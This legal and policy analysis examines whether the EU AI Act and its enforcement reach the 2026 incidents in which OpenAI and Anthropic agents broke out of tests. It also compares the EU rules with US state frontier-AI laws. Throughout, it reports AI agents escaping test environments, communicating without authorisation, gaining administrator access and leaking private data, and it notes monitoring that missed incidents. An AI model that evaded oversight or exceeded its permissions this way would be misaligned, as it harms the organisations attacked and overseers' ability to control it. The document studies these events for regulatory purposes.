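The stronger model did most of the damage. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release" model, which suggested that the company planned to release it. A week later OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. In its August technical report, OpenAI added that the prototype is comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, that it was trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and that only a few staff used it, for internal research.

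GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of private data into a public data set. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 to outside customers, with safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI describes the model as commercially available but does not say in which countries. EU customers could probably buy it by early July, since OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If so, one of the two attacking models was already on the EU market.

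GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a model of comparable scale probably did too. So both are presumably in the systemic-risk class if the Act covers them, and the only dispute is whether it does.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report.

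### The exemption for testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Without this exemption, a laboratory would have to document every experiment as if it were a product. On a plain reading, the exemption covers the internal prototype, because OpenAI was testing it and had not sold it to anyone.

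The same article makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. OpenAI's test arguably became a real-world test, though unintentionally, when the agents reached another company's live servers. A Commission official similarly thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report. The experts in the same report think the Act does not apply to such incidents, and Constantin (2026) also reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission has asked both companies for information.

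The official's reading makes some practical sense. A developer can reasonably ask not to be regulated while an experiment stays in the laboratory, but not once it is running on somebody else's servers.

The Act's text gives the official less support. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data. The definition describes a planned field trial, not a laboratory test that goes badly wrong. It also does not mention models.

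A more basic difficulty is that losing an exemption does not bring a model within the scope of the law. Even if Article 2(8) did not protect OpenAI's prototype, the Commission would still need a provision that makes the Act apply to it. For models, the Act requires placing on the market, which is not the same as causing damage to the EU market.

One scope provision does depend on effects. The Act applies to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when the output is used in the EU. Commands that an agent runs on a European server might count as such output. But a recital in the Act refers to output that is intended for use in the EU, and nobody at OpenAI intended the commands to run there. The provision also covers only AI systems. Testing hacking ability is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so OpenAI would have had very few extra duties even if the provision applied.

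The Commission has a much better case with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model did less of the damage. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, so it does not cover tests of a model already on sale. OpenAI could answer that it had tested a different version, with fewer safeguards, but that argument would probably fail because, under the Commission's guidelines, further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model. If it failed, OpenAI would have had to assess and reduce the model's risks during the test and report a serious incident to the AI Office.

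The timing also favoured OpenAI somewhat, because the break-in happened just before the Commission could fine model providers, although the providers' duties had already applied for almost a year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small digital companies that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

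### Recital 97 and the case for covering internal use

Besides testing unreleased models, companies use them for work such as writing code or helping to train the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, and wrote the paper for a legal commentary on the Act. He sets out the arguments for and against covering internal deployment under the Act in more detail than anyone else has, and favours covering most of it.

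The wording of the Act seems to count against that conclusion. A company's own use of an AI *system* can bring it under the Act, but for a general-purpose *model*, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, concludes from these definitions that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models.

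Pistillo gets around the wording with Recital 97, which explains how the legislators understood the model rules. His best argument has four steps:

1. A model can do little useful work until the company connects it to tools, files and permissions, and this makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the company lets its staff in the EU use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
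4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

If an American developer builds a coding assistant on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, then on this argument the developer has placed the model on the EU market, even though no customer knows the model exists.

The recital's exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models, because the legislators wanted the relevant duties always to apply to them. The sentence stating this is probably the strongest in the Act for people who want it to cover internal use, since companies tend to keep their most capable models to themselves at first.

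Pistillo's second argument is about the meaning of "placing on the market". The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and another EU law, on products linked to deforestation, uses that phrase to include use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines also list a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this argument. If using a model in your own business places it on the market, hardly anything is left of the distinction between placing on the market and putting into service.

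Finally, he argues that excluding internal models would produce an odd law, because the Act would apply to an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the most capable model in the world. This is a fair point about what legislators probably wanted, but it has limited force because an in-house system that is not high-risk has hardly any duties under the Act.

### The case against

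The main legal objection to Pistillo's four steps is that they depend on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this rule himself when he discusses Recital 109, which would widen the exemption for scientific research if a court took it literally. He therefore has to show that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means and does not add a trigger that the legislators left out of Article 2. A court could accept or reject this reading. "Supply" normally suggests that one party gives something to another, so it takes some effort to apply it to a company that supplies itself.

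The sentence about systemic-risk models is open to a similar objection. A systemic-risk model is by definition a general-purpose model. If the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development, those models cannot be systemic-risk models either, so the word "always" does not cover them. A supporter would answer that a model doing daily work for hundreds of employees is no longer in development. That seems right for a coding assistant, but it is much less obvious for a prototype that a handful of researchers use.

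A more practical weakness is that the second step requires use *in the Union*, and Pistillo admits that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. A developer could block its European staff from using an unreleased model. The AI Office would then lose its best argument, even though the model would be no safer.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, and he has good support in Recital 25, which treats product-oriented research separately. A developer that uses a model to speed up work on its next commercial model is doing product-oriented research, even if the people involved are scientists. He leaves open what happens when a company puts a general model into a system built only for science. The exemption applies to "AI systems or AI models", and the "or" might mean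 that a purely scientific system is enough for the exemption to apply.

OpenAI would have trouble using this exemption for its prototype, because it trained the model to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, abilities that companies also want in commercial products. Article 2(8) is the better defence, but few of the relevant facts are available. In Pistillo's scheme, testing before internal deployment is exempt, but internal deployment is not. The small number of staff who used the prototype were still at the exempt stage if they were only studying it. But if they had it do research for them, and at least one of them worked in the EU, OpenAI had arguably placed it on the market before July.

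Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". That is sensible advice, because no court has decided whether the rules cover models kept in-house, and a company that guesses wrong could be fined.

### What it means to cover the whole life cycle

When Henna Virkkunen defended the Act in October 2026, she also said that its rules cover the life cycle of models, Arab48 reports. Her statement may not contradict the experts who think the Act does not apply to the July incident, because the two sides could be talking about different models.

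She has good grounds for the claim. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life cycle. Article 55 and the Code both cover a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission about training compute usually arises months before anyone can buy the model.

All this is hard to reconcile with an article that exempts testing before release. One way to do it is to compare the Act with product law. A car maker must crash-test a new model before selling it, but crashing a prototype and then abandoning the car breaks no product rule. On this view, an accident before release does not in itself breach the AI Act. The developer would have to deal with it properly by the time it puts the model on sale, and explain in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable.

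On a stricter view, the duties begin with pre-training. The notification rule supports this view, because a developer that waits until the day of sale is too late to comply. So a developer planning to release a model has at least one duty during training, and probably more.

Neither view helps with a model that nobody will ever sell. The life cycle determines when the duties apply to a covered model, not which models the Act covers. Virkkunen can be right about the next model OpenAI plans to sell, while the experts are right about a prototype it had planned to keep to itself.

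Under the guidelines, the Act may still cover some of these prototypes. After pre-training, a developer often makes several versions of a model by training copies of it in different ways. These versions all count as one model, so if the provider sells any of them in the EU, it could be difficult to argue that the others are outside the Act.

Something like this may have happened on 19 July, when agents running on another internal OpenAI model gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, which it was then preparing to release, but calls it "a distinct model" because its later training was different. If "family" means that the two share a pre-training run, the Commission could call them one model, and OpenAI's decision never to sell that version would make no difference. The same would apply to the prototype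 behind the Hugging Face attack if it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale. OpenAI has disclosed that the prototype is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its size doesn't show whether it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale.

I think this route is more promising than Recital 97 because it does not depend on where a company's employees work. But it relies on non-binding guidelines and on a fact about training that only the developer knows.

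### What a regulator could have known

Even if the Act covers an internal model, the AI Office still has to find out that the model exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU rules with US state and proposed federal laws and found three gaps. They finished their analysis in January, before the July incident, so the incident is a fair test of it.

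The first gap is the uncertain scope of the rules. Kwon and Casper are fairly optimistic that the EU AI Act covers most general-purpose models that companies use internally. Their argument relies on Recital 97 and follows the same steps as Pistillo's, so it adds little independent support. Californian law, by contrast, mentions internal use explicitly.

They also found that the rules assume a fairly stable product. A company has to keep a model steady for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. It might fine-tune the model on its own code one week and connect it to other agents the next. The Code's duty to update the Model Report deals with this better than a fixed schedule would. But the company decides which changes are material, and it could judge each of twenty changes to be minor without considering their combined effect. OpenAI's account suggests that this is a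 realistic worry, because its reviewers later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

The third gap is that regulators have little information about internal models, which don't get the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that models on sale do. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing. An AI regulator mostly learns what the developer chooses to disclose, and may be unable to show that it is allowed to request more information without already having that information.

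The July break-in illustrates this. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a more serious compromise in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The people then in charge of the response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. An official in Brussels could not have learned what the company's own managers did not know. The public eventually heard about the attack because the victim had a capable security team.

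Kwon and Casper hope that the Code's incident reports will help, because they think signatories must file them even for a model that is never released. But that is only true if the model falls within the Act's scope. Their paper is a study of legal texts, so it can't show how often companies benefit from these gaps, and the July incident is one example, though a large one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

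Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview only to technology partners and cybersecurity companies it had selected, in a programme called Project Glasswing. European authorities were not among the first to see it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

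Some weeks later, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The offer does not establish when ENISA could start using the model or on what terms.

Whether the Act applied to Mythos depends more on Anthropic's business partners than on ENISA. The definition of placing on the market does not require general sale or a minimum number of customers, and it does not matter that Anthropic is American. If Anthropic gave a bank in Frankfurt access to Mythos to look for flaws in the bank's own software, that would very probably count as placing it on the market.

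Anthropic could object that a preview is a form of testing and that its partners were helping it prepare for a wider release. That argument would be convincing for an outside laboratory that received the model only to evaluate it, but not for a company that uses the model to protect its own systems, because that is what the product is for. And if the partners were testing the model in their real work, the exception for real-world conditions would also count against Anthropic.

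A better defence would be that none of the partners used the model in the EU. The Decoder does not name them or their countries, so the public record does not show whether this is true. An American company might also sign the contract in California and then let its engineers in Munich use the model. The Act does not make clear whether that counts as supply on the EU market, though it would be strange if a company could avoid the law by having its customers sign in another country.

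Access for a public authority is different. Anthropic would hardly be supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity if ENISA received it to assess its dangers, but the supply would look more like an ordinary free trial if ENISA used the model every day to search for flaws in European software.

If Anthropic placed Mythos on the EU market in April, it owed the AI Office a Model Report as a signatory of the Code, and the Commission would have had test results to read while still negotiating for access. The Commission could not have forced Anthropic to provide access, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

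The Decoder concludes that EU regulators depend on companies volunteering access. That was true in May, partly because of the Act's timetable. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models the Act covers. It may still have to rely on companies volunteering access to models that have no EU customers.

That gives the developer of a dangerous new model an unfortunate incentive to leave European customers out of the first group, since doing so postpones its European duties. Europe would still be in danger, because a hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Boston, and an attacker who steals or copies the model can use it against either. European defenders would also get the tool later. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its partners for this reason, but another company could.

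### Four situations compared

The table assumes a model capable enough for the systemic-risk class. The last column gives the more likely answer under the current text.

| Situation | Strongest reading for coverage | Strongest reading against | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test that the developer will never release | It shares a pre-training run with a model on sale in the EU, so the two are one model | Article 2(8) exempts testing, and the developer has supplied the model to nobody | Not covered, unless it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale |
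| A pre-release version | The life cycle begins with pre-training, and the developer must notify the Commission and assess risks before release | Article 2(8) exempts all testing until the day of release | Partly covered before release; the developer must have dealt with the risks by then |
| Internal research use | Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service | Article 2 requires placing on the market, and a recital cannot change that | Uncertain; best case for coverage if staff in the EU use the model for product work |
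| Selected customers only | Supply to one business in the EU is enough, even if it is free | The customers only evaluate the model, or none of them uses it in the EU | Covered if at least one business in the EU uses it in its own work |

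## The Commission's first enforcement steps since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test their models and fine them. It first demanded information within a month. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations. It had not announced formal proceedings against anyone.

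### The powers in order of severity

The AI Office normally starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held since 2025, to discuss with a provider how the company assesses and reduces its models' risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the formal powers build on one another.

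| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary | None |
| Order to reduce risk (Article 93) | Require a provider to meet its duties or add safeguards | None |
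| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Require a provider to limit a model's availability or take it off the EU market | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can fine a provider without first trying every other measure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that a provider risks a fine just by ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model.

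The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, or 3%. If turnover is below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the maximum is the fixed €15 million. The 7% maximum given in some press reports applies to the practices the Act bans, as Legal 500 explains. Christoph notes that the limit for model providers is also lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4% in the EU's data protection law.

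Withdrawal is the most drastic of these measures, but it does little against some of the dangers. It would work quickly for a model that customers reach through the developer's own website, though European firms that had built products on the model would also lose access to it. It would do nothing about a prototype that nobody in the EU can buy, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A fine could still hurt the prototype's developer, because the Commission calculates fines from worldwide turnover, but only if the developer had broken a rule that applied to it.

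The Commission can also settle a case. Before ordering a provider to act, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. OpenAI might promise, for example, never to switch off an agent's safeguards on a computer that has any route to the internet. Such a promise might be more useful than a fine, because it would give the Commission a clear rule about testing without years of argument over whether the Act covers the tested model. Christoph worries that the first dialogues could produce only vague assurances, leading other providers to conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

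### The August requests

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began. On 31 July, its officials confirmed that both companies had briefed it on their hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who is well placed to know because his law firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to *EU questions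 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

The Commission sent two sets of requests. According to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for the copyright set alone, but the other reports use that figure for all the requests together, so Mondaq may have applied the total to one set.

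The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The recipients' replies will show how far the Office's authority extends, because a fine or a market ban is a weaker threat to a company with few paying customers in Europe.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal talks. The copyright obligations are easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, whereas the Office needs expert judgement to decide whether a company has tested a model well enough. So the first fine for a model provider could easily be for missing documents.

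In the safety set, the Office asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. TVN24 reports that Virkkunen explained the guidance by saying that advanced models have become harder to assess, so evaluations need expertise and enough time.

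Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act requires providers to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than Article 55, since only the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code. But if the Commission treats outside evaluation as compulsory for everyone, Meta, which refused to sign, will have a reasonable argument against it in court.

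According to Mätzler, each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems the Office supervises, a company need not answer a "simple" request but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. A model provider would be unwise to assume that the same applies to it, given Wilson Sonsini's warning about ignored requests.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. This saves a small office some work, but Christoph had pointed out in May that asking every signatory of the Code would give the Office a routine baseline and reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. Talking informally with some companies and sending written questions to others makes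 their answers harder to compare.

### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

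Reports differ on what the Commission did between August and November. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies on 14 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, also reports that the Commission contacted them about the incidents that month. But the October reports were based on a statement Virkkunen made in Dublin, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in the August letters, so some of the October coverage was probably about those letters. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports two requests to each company in total, which would fit August and November.

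According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Office. However, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

That last remark matters for what the Office can achieve by asking. The threat of a fine should make a company that kept quiet about a known incident more honest next time, but a company that never noticed an incident can answer every question truthfully and still leave the Office with a false picture. Suppose a company's agents left their test environment 20 times and its monitoring detected ten of those incidents. If the Office asked how many had occurred, the company would honestly answer ten. It would also not have missed a reporting deadline under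 the Code, since it never learned of the other ten.

This makes the monitoring question the most important of the November set. Better reporting rules can only give the Office information that developers already have, and developers will have less of it if newer models are harder to monitor. The Office could check the answers against attack victims' reports to national cybersecurity authorities. That would reveal some incidents that a developer had missed, but not those the victim had also missed.

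### The position in early December

The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission had not formally found that either company had broken the Act, and it had not imposed a fine. Opening proceedings would only start a formal examination of whether there had been a breach. The October headlines about an EU investigation, including the one on Constantin's article, were premature, because no such examination had begun.

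Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Its case would then depend less on the break-in itself than on what the company had done beforehand to foresee and prevent it. This approach is sensible because Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development. It should work better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the unreleased prototype.

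The Commission has not been slow by its own standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks the cases still made platforms take the law more seriously.

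AI models change faster than social networks, however. If the Commission opens a case in January 2027, six months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. By November, outside researchers were testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model. A decision about GPT-5.6 Sol would be useful as a precedent, but it would come too late to make that model safer.

Enforcement also creates political tension. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal cases to increase the tension. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had still not decided in September whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries did not follow.

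### Staff and expertise

According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for late July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September.

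Forty people may be too few for about ten companies. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not read all the material on it in six days. The safety unit has to assess the risk information companies send it, continue the technical dialogues and prepare its own tests. The Omnibus has also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems that companies build on their own models, and for those inside very large platforms and search engines. Christoph expects this to worsen the staff shortage.

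Since August, people who work with a provider have been able to report violations to the Office confidentially through a whistleblower tool, and firms that build on a model have been able to complain about its developer through a separate channel, according to the European Commission. These channels create more work for the Office, but they are among the few ways for it to learn something that a company's management has not chosen to disclose. A member of a team like the one at OpenAI that noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in May could now report a similar discovery to the Office.

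Outside experts make up for some of the shortage. The Office can ask members of the 60-member Scientific Panel to evaluate a model, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. ENISA also supports the Commission. But few people are qualified to test frontier models, as Christoph points out. The Code also requires companies to hire independent evaluators, so the best person to examine a model for the Office may already have worked for its developer.

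Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a non-profit policy group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is roughly four times the 40 or so people now in the safety unit, which is the relevant comparison rather than the Office's total of 140. Nobody can know how much work the models of 2030 will create, so the case for any exact number is weaker than the case for hiring soon. The Office already has replies from more than 30 companies to assess and may soon have two formal investigations to run.

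### Virkkunen, Voss and the open letter

Virkkunen maintains that the EU is well equipped to deal with powerful models. In a speech Uuk reported in October, she praised the Act as a strong regulatory basis for dealing with the problems AI bots cause.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, disagrees, although he is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and belongs to the same party. After the summer's incidents, he said that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast, and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability rules, which determine who pays for the damage that AI causes.

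The open letter of November 2026 came from three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and the members of Parliament and researchers mentioned earlier. They wrote to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

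Their most important criticism is that the strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

In the Heron example, the AI Office could repeat the hacking test with its own staff. If they succeeded in 10 attempts out of 20, instead of the company's 3, Heron would have reached the tier at which the company had promised not to release it. To check the declared compute total, the Office could ask for records of how many chips the company had used and for how long.

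Article 91 already allows the Office to ask for such records, and Article 92 allows it to run such a test if the company's information is insufficient. On this point the letter supports Virkkunen's view of the law and Voss's view of how the Commission has used it. The demand for quick escalation is less convincing, because the companies had not yet replied to the November questions when the letter was written, and a fine based on an unfinished inquiry could fail in court.

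### What enforcement can fix and what needs new law

Better enforcement would solve some of the problems in the earlier cases and leave others as they are.

| Problem | What the Commission can do now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks a provider's declared compute or test results | Demand records and repeat the tests | Nothing |
| A provider reports incidents late or incompletely | Ask questions and impose fines, if the Act covers the model | A duty to report incidents with models outside the Act |
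| A company that has not signed the Code uses no outside evaluators | Argue that its testing is not state of the art | An explicit duty to use them |
| A developer tests a dangerous prototype that it will never sell | Argue that the Act applies and risk losing in court | Clear rules for unreleased models |
| A specialised biology model is dangerous | Stretch the meaning of "general-purpose" | A power to designate such models |
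| The victim of an attack wants compensation | Nothing, since a fine does not compensate the victim | EU rules on liability for AI |

The first row is the only one that requires just staff and the will to act. In the next three, the Commission has an argument under the present text and could strengthen it by winning a case, which is partly why formal proceedings against OpenAI would be worthwhile. If the EU's Court of Justice decided that the Act did not cover the prototype, legislators would know what to change, though such a ruling could take years.

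The last row supports Voss's complaint about liability. Suppose an escaped agent shuts down a hospital in Lyon. The Commission might fine the developer hundreds of millions of euros, but the hospital would receive none of it. It would have to sue under national law and might struggle to prove that anyone was at fault, since no person had ordered the attack. Some members of Parliament have proposed liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. These could also help with supervision, because a hospital claiming damages would have its own reason to investigate what the developer had done.

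## Who carries the strictest duties: the EU and US state laws compared

California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026) have passed laws for roughly the same models that the EU puts in its systemic-risk class. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law-firm note, concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". The EU and state laws agree only partly on who should carry the strictest duties.

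### Three state laws that share their wording

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has most of the law's duties.

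SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
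- evade the control of its developer or user

These overlap with three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. They leave out large-scale manipulation and the wider harms to fundamental rights that the EU includes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one that mostly uses the wording of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required safety frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states, although New York also requires the framework to be detailed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*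 (SB 315) uses the same definitions and adds a yearly outside audit.

This copying makes the three laws weaker evidence of a consensus. If three legislatures had separately arrived at 10^26 operations and $500 million, that would suggest the numbers had some merit. New York and Illinois may simply have wanted to spare companies three different sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the laws achieve even that. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork".

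### The rules side by side

The EU column includes the Code of Practice. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
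| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
| Safety plan | Framework, sent to the AI Office | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
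| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

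The penalties differ most. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which would have little effect on a company with a yearly revenue of $20 billion, since it takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company is $600 million.

The revenue test also means that a smaller company with a powerful model has lighter duties in California than in the EU. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If it sells the model in the EU, it has the same systemic-risk duties as Google. In California it must publish a short transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it needs no safety framework. The penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large frontier developers, so neither would apply if the start-up ignored even these lighter duties.

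### What the laws share

The EU and the three state laws all put the heaviest duties for catastrophic risk on the few companies that train models with the most compute. In the recruitment example, the software firm and the employer would have no duties under the state laws. The EU gives both of them duties, but these are meant to prevent unfair hiring, which the state laws do not address.

This shared choice makes sense. Teichmann lists four principles for dividing duties among companies: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, and knows how much compute it has used. It can also foresee some general dangers, such as help with malware or chemical weapons, long before an employer in another industry starts using the model. The employer knows what the tool is for and who checks its output, which mostly helps prevent unfair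 rejections.

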